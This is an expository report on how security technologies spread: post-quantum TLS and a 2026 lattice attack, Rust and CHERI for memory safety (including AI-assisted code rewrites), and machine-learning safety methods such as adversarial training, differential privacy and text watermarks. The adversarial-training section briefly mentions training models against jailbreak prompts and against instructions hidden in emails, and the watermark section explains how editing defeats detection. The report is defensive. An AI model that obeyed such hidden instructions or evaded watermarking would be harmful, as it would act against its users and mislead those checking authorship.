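In 2022, Cloudflare enabled an early hybrid for all the websites it serves. Westerbaan's *Birth of the post quantum internet* puts these at about 20% of the internet and says Google followed on its own servers in 2023. Chrome began using a draft version by default in April 2024, according to *Post quantum TLS is already on and it broke your router*.

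In March 2024, hybrids protected nearly 2% of connections to Cloudflare that used the latest version of TLS. They protected 52% of human web traffic by Cloudflare's 2025 annual review, according to heise's *Cloudflare Report*, and about 70% of browser traffic by September 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026). GeekRadar also reports that only about 15% of the customer servers from which Cloudflare fetches pages supported the hybrid.

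These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts requests and the second counts servers. But we would expect such a gap if gatekeepers matter. Chrome's developers can change a billion browsers with an update, whereas each owner of an old server has to do some work. DNSSEC had the same imbalance, but the hybrid had the advantage that a browser could offer it to every server and fall back on Curve25519 if the server didn't support it.

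The purchasing requirement had less to do with the switch to quantum-resistant encryption than the history of AES might suggest. Under the NSA's rules for national-security systems, new purchases generally have to comply after a January 1 deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), but most browser traffic had switched before then. NIST's choice still mattered because it gave everyone the same algorithm to build. OpenSSH made a different hybrid its default in 2022, three months before NIST chose Kyber, and later switched to ML-KEM.

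A standard and a purchasing requirement haven't been enough to get ML-DSA widely adopted. ML-DSA is a signature algorithm from the same competition as ML-KEM, and NIST standardised both on the same day. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, found ML-DSA much less common in protocols than ML-KEM. Adopting it is less urgent, because a future quantum computer can decrypt recorded messages but can't impersonate a website in a past conversation. Its signatures are also much larger, at 2,420 bytes or more compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme, and opening one web connection usually involves several. Certificate authorities have to change their systems too, so a browser maker can't introduce it alone.

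### The lattice attack of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking some problems on structured lattices, the kind of lattice that ML-KEM uses. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which assessed the result, as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

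The attack concerns how security grows with the size $n$ of each block in the table $A$. Suppose the best old attack took $2^{n/2}$ steps and the new one takes

$$n^{\log_2 n} = 2^{(\log_2 n)^2}.$$

If $n$ doubles from 256 to 512, the computation needed for the old attack rises from $2^{128}$ to $2^{256}$, while the new attack's rises only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. The real attack has a much larger exponent, which also depends on the number of blocks. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far out of reach. ML-KEM also keeps $n$ at 256 and adds blocks to reach higher security levels, so its larger versions avoid the kind of growth that most favors the new attack.

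CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether improvements will reduce the work needed to break systems in use. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and using hybrids that combine algorithms with different mathematical foundations. It also wants NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. That would help designs like FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, because Anthropic found no better attack on such lattices and some of its results strengthened the case for them. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to speed up their switch.

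Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had by then given a more pressing reason to hurry. On December 5 they disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

An NSA advisory of December 2 lists algorithms to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this list that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already favoured the alternatives that the advisory recommends. Hurst's objection is a good one, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. If Valsorda is right,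 people who moved from P-256 to Curve25519 because they distrusted the government avoided a possible back door but not a weakness that both curves share.

Companies had adopted hybrids mainly in case the new algorithm failed, but the old one may have failed first. If so, someone who recorded a connection that used only Curve25519 may be able to read it much sooner than expected, while ML-KEM still protects the hybrid connections. The hybrid doesn't protect signatures, so an attacker who could forge a website's elliptic-curve signature could still impersonate the site to new visitors. Valsorda notes that the NSA, which had opposed hybrids, now accepts combining Curve25519 with ML-KEM because it is the most widely available solution.

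Companies also changed their plans within days of the news. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for moving fully to post-quantum cryptography, including signatures, from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

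## Rust and CHERI, 2001 to 2026: two ways to prevent memory errors

A strong encryption algorithm is no protection if the program running it leaks the key. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL's C code. Anyone could send a server a message of a few bytes, claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and ask for it back. The server returned the message plus whatever was next to it in memory, which sometimes included the website's private key.

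Stack canaries don't stop this attack, because it only reads memory. A length check would have stopped it, but adding such checks throughout C programs had slowed them down too much. Rust, a programming language, and CHERI, a processor design, both aim to prevent these errors with less slowdown. Google and Microsoft ship products containing Rust code, while most organisations working with CHERI are still testing it.

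### Cyclone

In 2001 researchers at Cornell University and AT&T Labs began work on Cyclone, a dialect of C that ruled out memory errors. A C pointer is just an address, so the compiler can't determine how much memory it points to. Cyclone had several kinds of pointer. One could refer only to a single item, so it needed no length. Another stored the length of an array, and the program checked every access against that length.

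Cyclone also had to stop programs from using memory they had already freed. It divided memory into regions, each of which the program freed all at once. For example, one function's temporary data formed a region. Every pointer's type included its region, and the compiler rejected any program in which a pointer might outlive its region. This check added no work while the program ran.

The researchers had to change about 8% of the lines in C programs to move them to Cyclone. Programs that mostly waited for the network ran about as fast as in C, but programs that did heavy computation took up to three times as long. No major company adopted Cyclone, and its developers stopped supporting it some time after releasing version 1.0 in 2006.

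Cyclone's ideas survived in Rust, whose reference manual names Cyclone as one of the sources of the language's approach to memory. Judged only by its users, Cyclone would have seemed a failure, but it helped to shape a language that runs on billions of phones. That took more than a decade, and Cyclone's developers had no control over it.

### Ownership and borrowing

This short piece of Rust contains a mistake:

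```rust
let mut names = vec!["Anna", "Ben"];
let first = &names[0];
names.push("Clara");
println!("{first}");
```

The first line creates a list, and the second creates a reference to its first item. The third line adds a name. If the list has no room left, the program has to copy it to a bigger block of memory and give back the old block. But `first` would still point into the old block, which the program may by then have reused for something else. The equivalent C++ program compiles and may pass its tests, which makes such use-after-free errors hard to find. Rust's compiler refuses to build the program, because it enforces four rules:

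1. Every value has exactly one owner, such as the variable `names`. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the value.
2. Assigning a list to another variable moves the ownership, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. The program therefore can't free the same list twice.
3. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through references. If $r$ read-only references and $w$ references that allow changes are in use at the same time, then Rust requires

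$$w = 0 \quad\text{or}\quad (w = 1 \text{ and } r = 0).$$

4. No reference may outlive the value it refers to. This rule resembles Cyclone's rule about regions.

The example breaks the third rule because adding Clara changes the list while `first` is still in use. If the programmer printed `first` before adding Clara, the compiler would accept the program.

Languages such as Java prevent the same errors with a garbage collector, which periodically finds and frees data the program can no longer reach. This takes extra memory and can pause the program, so it is poorly suited to operating systems and browser engines. Rust doesn't need a garbage collector because its compiler works out where each value's owner goes out of scope and inserts an instruction there to free the value.

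Some array lengths aren't known until a program runs, so Rust can't always check in advance that an index is within bounds. It makes the remaining checks while the program runs and stops the program if an index is too large. The compiler removes many of the checks it can prove unnecessary, so Rust programs usually run about as fast as C programs.

The rules also reject some safe programs and take time to get used to. For work such as controlling hardware or calling C code, programmers can mark a block of code `unsafe`, which permits a few operations that the compiler can't check.

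### Mozilla and Firefox

Graydon Hoare began Rust in 2006 as a personal project while working for Mozilla, which started paying for it in 2009. Early versions had a garbage collector, but the developers removed it before releasing Rust 1.0 in May 2015.

Mozilla put a small Rust component for reading video files into Firefox in 2016. Firefox 57, the 2017 release that also introduced verified Curve25519 code, had a much larger one, which uses all of the processor's cores at once to work out how each part of a web page should look. Mozilla had twice tried to spread this work across cores in C++ and given up. When several cores change the same data, the errors are very hard to find, but Rust's third rule prevents the worst of them. Mozilla therefore had a reason besides security to use Rust. It later counted 69 security bugs in the history of the old C++ component and found that Rust would have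 prevented 51 of them.

Because Mozilla controlled Firefox, Rust was an outside design only for the companies that adopted it later. They had to decide whether to rely on a language whose main sponsor was in trouble. In August 2020 Mozilla laid off about 250 people, including many who worked on Rust. An independent Rust Foundation took over in February 2021, and Windows Central's *Microsoft is a founding member company of the Rust Foundation* (2021) lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Huawei, Google and Mozilla as its founders. Microsoft later gave the foundation $1 million, which paid for infrastructure staff and fellowships, among other things (Rust Foundation, 2024).

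Nicholas Matsakis, who helps lead Rust's design, told a conference that the project had spent years solving developers' problems and winning users because it needed to do so to survive, GeekWire reported. Cyclone's developers had less reason to do this because they were researchers, who could succeed by publishing papers.

### The Android data

Google announced support for Rust in Android in 2021. It used Rust for new code and left most of the old C and C++ code alone. Bugs are concentrated in new code, because people have had years to find the ones in old code, so a system can become safer fairly quickly even if its old code isn't rewritten. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

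Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported the results for Google:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety bugs as a share of Android's vulnerabilities | Below 20% in 2025, for the first time |
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | About 0.2 in Rust, about 1,000 in C and C++ |
| Medium and large changes that Google had to undo (rollbacks) | About four times rarer in Rust than in C++ |
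| Time in code review | About 25% shorter in Rust |
| Revisions before a change of similar size was accepted | About 20% fewer in Rust |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share in the first row didn't fall just because other kinds of bug became more common. Rust wasn't the only cause, since Android's developers also wrote more code in Kotlin, another memory-safe language, and improved their other defences.

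The density figure for Rust comes from a single bug in about five million lines, which was in `unsafe` code and which Google fixed before release. One bug is very little to base an estimate on, but the gap with C and C++ is too large to be due to chance. If the true average were 5.6 bugs in five million lines, about the highest value consistent with finding one, the density would be 1.1 per million, still about 900 times lower than in C and C++. People have also had less time to find bugs in the Rust code, but even if they have found only one in ten, the density is about 500 times lower.

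The figures on rollbacks and review time are easier to doubt, because nobody assigned engineers or tasks to a language at random. The people who chose Rust may have been more careful or more enthusiastic. They may also have used it mostly for new, self-contained components, while their colleagues changed tangled C++ code that was more likely to break.

Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size and counted only Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. He also found that Rust's rollback rate kept falling as its use grew. If keen early adopters had caused the difference, it should have shrunk as more ordinary developers adopted Rust. These findings are fairly good evidence that the difference did not come from who chose Rust, but it could still come from what they used Rust for. A better test would compare new Rust and C++ components written by the same teams.

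Google had a reason to continue with Rust even if nobody ever attacked the code. Rust seems to make rollbacks rarer, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and each rollback disrupts other people's work.

### Linux, Ubuntu and Microsoft

Linux first accepted Rust code in 2022 and dropped Rust's "experimental" label with Linux 7.0. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) puts Rust at 120,019 of the kernel's 31 million lines, or 0.39%, and more than half of those lines are third-party code bundled with the kernel. But new drivers for some parts of the kernel must now be written in Rust, so Rust's share should grow.

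The kernel's leading developers disagree about how much this helps. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, says that Rust fixes some easy bugs but "does not fix the logic errors". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions, thinks Rust would have caught about 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. They could both be right, because easy bugs are common and Kroah-Hartman is counting bugs, while Torvalds may be thinking of the ones that do the most damage.

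Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has gone further with Rust outside the kernel. A volunteer project called uutils rewrote in Rust the basic commands for tasks such as copying and deleting files. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, made most of the new versions standard in 2025 and the rest in October 2026. Before finishing the switch, Canonical paid for an audit that found 113 problems in the new code. None was a memory error, but some were serious. For example, a user who typed `kill -1` could end every program they had permission to stop. The old commands had been corrected over decades, and the volunteers had to rediscover many of those details.

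Microsoft became interested in Rust in 2019 because of memory bugs in its C++ code, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2020). In September 2022, Mark Russinovich, the technical head of its cloud business, wrote that it was "time to halt starting any new projects in C/C++" (halyph, *Microsoft Gets Rusty*, 2025). In 2026, Rust became one of the company's Tier-1 languages, along with C++, C# and TypeScript. Microsoft's teams no longer have to set up their own tools for Rust, according to Linuxiac's *Rust Is Now a Tier-1 Programming Language at Microsoft* (2026).

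Much of the delay came from making Rust work with Microsoft's debugging, security and repair tools. These rely on the company's own C++ compiler, so a dedicated team connected Rust to the part of that compiler that produces machine code. The Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*, a guest post by an engineer on Microsoft's Rust team, reports that more than 100 code repositories use the connection but that C++ still dominates. Microsoft therefore supports Rust well but has not made it the default. According to Botmonster Tech, someone who took apart a Windows 11 installation found Rust in only six components, one of them from another company.

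### AI-assisted rewriting

Rust doesn't make old C code safer until somebody rewrites that code in Rust, and until recently that was too much work for most projects. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside the browser, had 535,496 lines in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, thought that three engineers would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust and couldn't fix other bugs in the meantime. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude rewrite it in 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once.

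Bun puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Some copies translated the code while others looked for mistakes in it. Bun's tests made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One occurred because the old program did necessary work inside a kind of check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the new version skipped that work. About 4% of the new code is inside `unsafe` blocks.

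The estimate of three engineers is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model he used. But Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's coding tool has run on the Rust version since June and that "barely anyone noticed", as expected of a successful rewrite.

At 31 cents a line, translating the whole Linux kernel would cost about $10 million. The real cost would probably be much higher, because Linux has no test suite as thorough as Bun's and many drivers can't run without particular hardware.

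Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company tried the method on a smaller scale with giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, and the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) gives the details in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*. Google's Gemini translated about 3,000 lines, and engineers corrected its handling of pointers where the Rust code met C. They had both versions decode more than 30 million real images and compared the results. Further automatic testing exposed an error that made the C version write outside its memory. Outside researchers later reported the same error publicly, but by then Google was already using the Rust version. It ran as fast as the original and let Google remove the sandbox around the old library, which made the slowest responses faster.

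AI also makes it riskier to keep code in C and C++. Groß (2026) reports in *Fuzzers vs. AI* that over six months Google's AI system found 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while a conventional testing tool found 37. Attackers can use similar systems. Finding and fixing bugs in old code instead of rewriting it may be enough for some programs, but the owner has to find every important bug before an attacker does, and has to start again whenever the code changes.

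Even when AI can translate a program into Rust cheaply, someone still has to maintain the result. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a C program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2026 two outsiders published AI-assisted rewrites of it in Rust, one at a claimed cost of $8,600. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) argued that writing the code once was never the hard part of software. He also pointed out that the AI could rely on curl's documentation, its thousands of tests and years of its published code.

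An earlier attempt to bring Rust into curl supports him. In 2020 ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, paid to have curl use Hyper, a Rust library, for web traffic. It worked in nearly all cases, but few users asked for it, and hardly anyone who knew both programs wanted to do the remaining work. Stenberg removed Hyper support at the end of 2024. Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, propose using AI to rewrite important open-source libraries that have too few maintainers. Those libraries may need the help most, but they are also the least likely to have someone who can maintain the new version.

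Rust code also has security bugs. An AI-assisted audit of Rust projects had confirmed 63 problems by August 2026, according to Openwall (2026). Anthropic found a compiler error, more than seven years old, that let a five-line program without any `unsafe` code read freed memory (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*).

### A CHERI capability

CHERI is for people who want to keep their C code. The University of Cambridge and SRI International began it in 2010, and Peter Neumann, one of the designers of PSOS, was among its leaders. It replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which resemble the protected tokens in PSOS. On a 64-bit processor, a capability is 128 bits long, twice the length of an ordinary pointer, and contains an address, the limits of the memory it can be used to access, and a list of permissions. A separate tag bit records whether the capability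 is valid.

Suppose a program asks for a 64-byte buffer.

1. The program gets a capability with the address $a = 1000$, the start $b = 1000$, the end $e = 1064$, and permission to read and write.
2. As the program moves through the buffer, $a$ changes but $b$ and $e$ stay the same.
3. Whenever the program reads or writes $s$ bytes, the processor checks the tag, the permission and whether

$$b \le a \quad\text{and}\quad a + s \le e.$$

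4. If an attacker sends 68 bytes, the 65th would go to address 1064. Since $1064 + 1 > 1064$, the processor refuses and normally stops the program.
5. The program can make a new capability from this one, for instance to let a library read only the first ten bytes. The new one can never have wider limits or more permissions.
6. If the program or an attacker writes ordinary data over a capability, the processor clears its tag, and the program can't use it any more.

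SoftBound made the same comparison in software, but in CHERI the limits travel with the address, so an old library can't leave them behind.

CHERI's basic design would not catch the mistake in the Rust example. After the program frees the old list, `first` still has a valid tag and correct limits, so the processor lets the program read memory that may now hold something else. CHERI systems can search memory for capabilities that point to freed memory and cancel them, but this takes extra work.

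In 2019 the British government started Digital Security by Design, a programme to bring CHERI into industry. The programme helped pay for Morello, an experimental Arm board with four CHERI-enabled processor cores. Arm made only a limited number of the boards.

### Fifteen teams with Morello boards

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gave boards and up to a year of funding to 15 teams from industry and universities. The teams, which included makers of drone controls, a smart camera and vehicle monitoring systems, chose their own software to move to CHERI. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) analysed their final reports and identified six blockers.

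| Blocker | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | One team couldn't install a Python package because nobody had moved the libraries it needed |
| Knowledge premium | Instructions were out of date, or written for experts |
| Missing utilities | Teams had to work without their usual programming environments and code checkers |
| Performance | One networking framework at times handled 35% less traffic |
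| Platform instability | Processors reset themselves, and some drivers crashed the operating system |
| Technical debt | A build tool worked out the type of machine from the size of a pointer, and 128-bit pointers confused it |

He also found three things that helped: CHERI's tools were unusually good at finding memory bugs, the teams' code generally improved, and most programs needed few changes. One team moved a library of 216,650 lines to CHERI by adding ten lines and changing 39, or about 0.02%. At Cyclone's rate of 8%, it would have had to change more than 17,000. But teams sometimes needed a long time to find the few lines they had to change.

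The study has some weaknesses. Faily classified the reports alone, and the teams hardly tested whether their programs had become more secure. Many of the teams' problems came from an experimental board and a little-used operating system, so a finished product might not have them. The 35% loss is well above the level at which Szekeres and colleagues expected companies to refuse a defence, but Faily couldn't tell whether CHERI itself or the board's early design caused it.

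Faily is also more sceptical than CHERI's promoters about how much protection it provides. He judged that by default CHERI prevents only two of the ten most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a widely used list. A processor that stops a program after an error may be a good defence for a web server, but not for a drone in flight.

CHERI is useful only if people can buy the chips, and Faily describes a deadlock over their supply. Software companies want evidence that moving to CHERI is worthwhile before they commit, while chip makers want evidence of demand before they build. Neither can easily get that evidence unless the other goes first.

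### The first CHERIoT chips

Microsoft designed a smaller version of CHERI, called CHERIoT, for simple connected devices such as sensors and controllers. In March 2026 CHERIoT's developers announced the first chips, made by the British start-up SCI Semiconductor, in a post written by one of the company's founders. The chips protect against use-after-free errors, which is easier to do on a small chip.

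SCI raised £5 million in September. *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026) quotes SCI's chief executive calling demand "overwhelming", but it also lists about £2 million in orders compared with £7.7 million in government contracts, so by SCI's own figures the company still gets most of its business from the state.

The government is also trying to organise buyers. In April it helped launch a CHERI Adoption Collective, whose members include the telecoms company BT and the electricity companies National Grid and SSE, according to EnSilica (2026), a chip company that is also a member. The collective resembles the coordinated group that Ozment and Schechter suggested for protocols that nobody wants to adopt first.

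The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) describes CHERI use as growing but concentrated in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. Hardware was maturing more slowly than software, and the barriers to adoption included a shortage of production chips and limited commercial demand. The alliance exists to promote CHERI, and the British government paid for the assessment, so neither had a reason to understate adoption.

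CHERI would reach far more people in phones than in factory controllers, but the government's researchers thought phones were unlikely to adopt it in the near term. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* explains that CHERI would have to compete for chip space with features that customers want more, and that each new chip design takes a long time. Meanwhile, Apple has built a cheaper, partial defence into its newer iPhones that gives each piece of memory a small tag and checks that pointers match it.

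### Comparing Rust and CHERI

| Condition | Rust | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Low running cost | Yes, about as fast as C | Uncertain, with some large slowdowns on a prototype |
| Compatibility | Needs new code, but works alongside old C code | Needs few changes to C code, but a new processor and operating system |
| Stand-alone benefit | Yes, from the first component | Yes for a device maker, but only once somebody sells the chip |
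| Gatekeeper | Google, Canonical and Linux's maintainers let it into their products | No maker of mainstream processors has put it into a main product line |
| Forcing event | Continuing memory attacks and government pressure | The same |
| Integrator | Teams at Mozilla, Google and Microsoft | Arm and Microsoft for prototypes, small companies for products |
| Side benefit | Easier parallel code, fewer rollbacks | Finds bugs during testing |

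Memory attacks gave companies the same reason to adopt both designs, so the attacks can't explain why Rust is ahead. Compatibility with old code can't explain it either, at least when measured by lines changed, because a company can move a large C library to CHERI by changing a few dozen lines but has to rewrite it for Rust.

A better explanation is that a company can start using Rust on a much smaller scale. Google's engineers could write one component with a free compiler, connect it to the C++ code around it, and remove it if it caused trouble. A company that wants CHERI needs somebody to design and manufacture a processor. If the design costs £20 million and each chip earns an extra £2, the manufacturer has to sell

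$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{2} = 10{,}000{,}000$$

chips to recover its money. (These numbers are invented.) Rust also required a large investment, but Mozilla made it before the other companies had to decide, partly because it wanted a faster browser.

Rust reached Firefox's users ten years after Hoare began it. At 16 years, CHERI's age now, Rust was in Android and had just entered Linux. CHERI's slower progress may be normal for hardware, since Intel took about two decades to put shadow stacks into its processors. Hardware's longer cycle explains why CHERI chips arrived late, but it doesn't explain why commercial orders are still so small compared with government contracts.

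AI could help or harm CHERI. SCI's chief executive says that AI systems are exposing so many vulnerabilities in existing code that customers now take memory safety seriously. But CHERI appeals mainly to people with C programs that they can't afford to rewrite, and there will be fewer of them if translation still costs about 31 cents a line. The best remaining customers may be makers of aircraft, weapons and power stations, who would have to get a rewritten program certified again however little the translation cost. They would also need certification for CHERI, and Faily found that the evidence needed for this was often missing.

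## Machine learning safety methods from outside the leading companies, 2014 to 2024

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so it can fail even when every line of its code is correct. CHERI can stop a car's software from reading memory it shouldn't, for example, but not from misreading a road sign. Between 2014 and 2024, universities and nonprofits published many methods for making models safer. Several of these also change the model's ordinary answers, so users are more likely to notice them than a stack canary.

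### Adversarial training

In 2013 researchers showed that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could make a model mislabel it. One remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking a model while training it so that it learns to withstand the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down exactly what such training should achieve. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers, and $L$ a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. An attacker may add any change $d$ from a set $A$ of small changes. The goal is

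$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d\in A} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)\Big].$$

The attacker picks the worst allowed change to each image, and the model is trained to do as well as possible on average against those changes. Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so the team, all at MIT, altered each image in seven small steps meant to worsen the model's answer, then trained the model on the altered images.

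They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The protected model made more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. Suppose attackers alter a share $a$ of the images that a product receives. The protected model is right more often overall only if

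$$42.3a > 7.9(1-a),$$

which means that $a$ has to exceed about 16%. Few products face that much attack. If a mistake caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%, so the method could still suit something like a face-recognition lock. Training also takes roughly eight times as much computation, because seven attack steps come before each update.

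Later researchers narrowed the gap but did not close it. By 2024 the best published model classified about 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Makers of language models now apply the idea more loosely, training on prompts that got past their safeguards. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it had trained Gemini this way against malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents. But nobody can define the set $A$ as neatly for sentences as for pixels, so the goal of this training is less clear.

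### Seven flawed defences out of nine

Many other defences seemed to offer protection with fewer drawbacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. When their developers tested them, all nine had withstood attackers who knew exactly how the model worked.

Seven of the nine defenses shared a flaw that made the usual attacks fail without making the model much more robust. New attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly, and in four cases reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. MIT's adversarial training held up, leaving the model with 47% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues published these results about three months before the conference.

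They left out two defences with mathematical proofs, so their result applies to defences supported only by tests. Like Schell in the 1970s, they pointed out that withstanding some attacks doesn't prove a defence is secure.

Seven of the nine defences had the flaw. There is little public evidence of how companies reacted, but they now had good reason to distrust published prototypes. The cautious policy is to wait until independent researchers have attacked a new defence for a few years. NIST's competitions organise roughly this kind of testing for ciphers, but machine learning had no comparable institution. Mądry and colleagues had to organise their own test by publishing their code and inviting people to attack their models.

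### Differential privacy

Models can also reveal their training data, for instance by repeating a stranger's phone number. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006. Two of them worked at Microsoft and two at universities in Israel, so the idea came only partly from outside industry.

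Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's records. A randomised computation $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the result is nearly as likely without any one person's data as with it. Later work added $\delta$, a tiny allowance for failure, to the original definition.

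For example, a company may want to know how many people visit a certain medical website. Each phone secretly flips a coin. On heads it reports the truth. On tails it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A visitor's phone then reports "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else's 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. One report reveals little, but the company can still estimate the total. If a share $p$ of people visit the site, the share of "yes" reports is

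$$q = 0.25 + 0.5p,$$

so if 40% of phones report "yes", about 30% of people visited.

Google began collecting statistics from Chrome with a more elaborate version of this in 2014, and Apple started using differential privacy on iPhones in 2016. With millions of users the noise mostly averages out, so the companies lost little accuracy. They could also choose how much privacy to give. Academic researchers found in 2017 that Apple's system on Mac computers allowed an $\varepsilon$ of up to 16 a day. Since $e^{16}$ is nearly nine million, the mathematical guarantee for a full day's data was very weak.

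Training a model privately is harder. The standard method, published in 2016, came mainly from Google researchers, including Martín Abadi, who had helped propose control-flow integrity.

1. For each example $i$ in a batch of $B$, the software computes the gradient $g_i$, the direction in which that example would push the model's adjustable numbers.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$.
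3. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise $N$ in proportion to $C$, and divides by $B$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + N\right).$$

4. It uses $\tilde g$ to update the model, then starts on the next batch.

One unusual example, such as a page with someone's phone number, can't change the model more than $C$ allows, and the noise hides even that change. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. Larger batches help, because the software divides the same noise by a larger $B$, but they require more computation.

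Google went furthest with VaultGemma (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), a language model with a billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. Its $\varepsilon$ is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). It answered about 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with about 40% for a non-private Google model of the same size. Google judged it comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier.

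The guarantee also covers each sequence rather than each person. If someone's details appear in ten sequences, the limit for all ten together is $\varepsilon = 20$, which is practically no limit. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that privacy also makes models less factually reliable.

By 2026 differential privacy had become an established way to collect statistics, and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) extends it to statistics about how people use AI. No frontier developer has announced that it trained its main model with differential privacy. Companies have thus adopted the method where the noise it adds has little effect on their products, but not where it would set a product back by years.

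### Text watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise a model's writing. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published an influential design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The watermark changes those probabilities slightly.

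1. The software feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function.
2. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount $b$, which multiplies its odds against any red token by $e^b$.
4. The model chooses the next token as usual, and the software makes new lists for the one after that.

Suppose a model has written "The film was" and gives "dull" and "boring" a 50% chance each. If $b = 2$ and only "dull" is green, its chance rises to 88%. After a different word, "boring" might be green instead. When there is only one sensible choice, the watermark has almost no effect. If the model gives "Paris" a 99.9% chance after "The capital of France is", "Paris" still has a 99.3% chance when it is red and everything else is green. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains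 that a simpler version excludes red tokens altogether, which can spoil the text when the only sensible word is red.

Anyone with the key can then recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of $T$ tokens should contain about $T/2$ of them. The detector computes how far the count $G$ is from that:

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

With 140 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is about 5.7. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in ten million texts.

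Editing weakens the pattern quickly. If someone replaces 50 of the 200 tokens, no two of them adjacent, the lists for the 50 tokens that follow them also change. About half of these 100 tokens will be green by chance, and the other 100 should still include about 70 green ones. The total falls to 120 and $z$ to 2.8. Human text would reach that score about 0.3% of the time, so a university that used it as the threshold and checked 10,000 honest essays would accuse about 30 innocent students.

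### Google's watermark and OpenAI's delay

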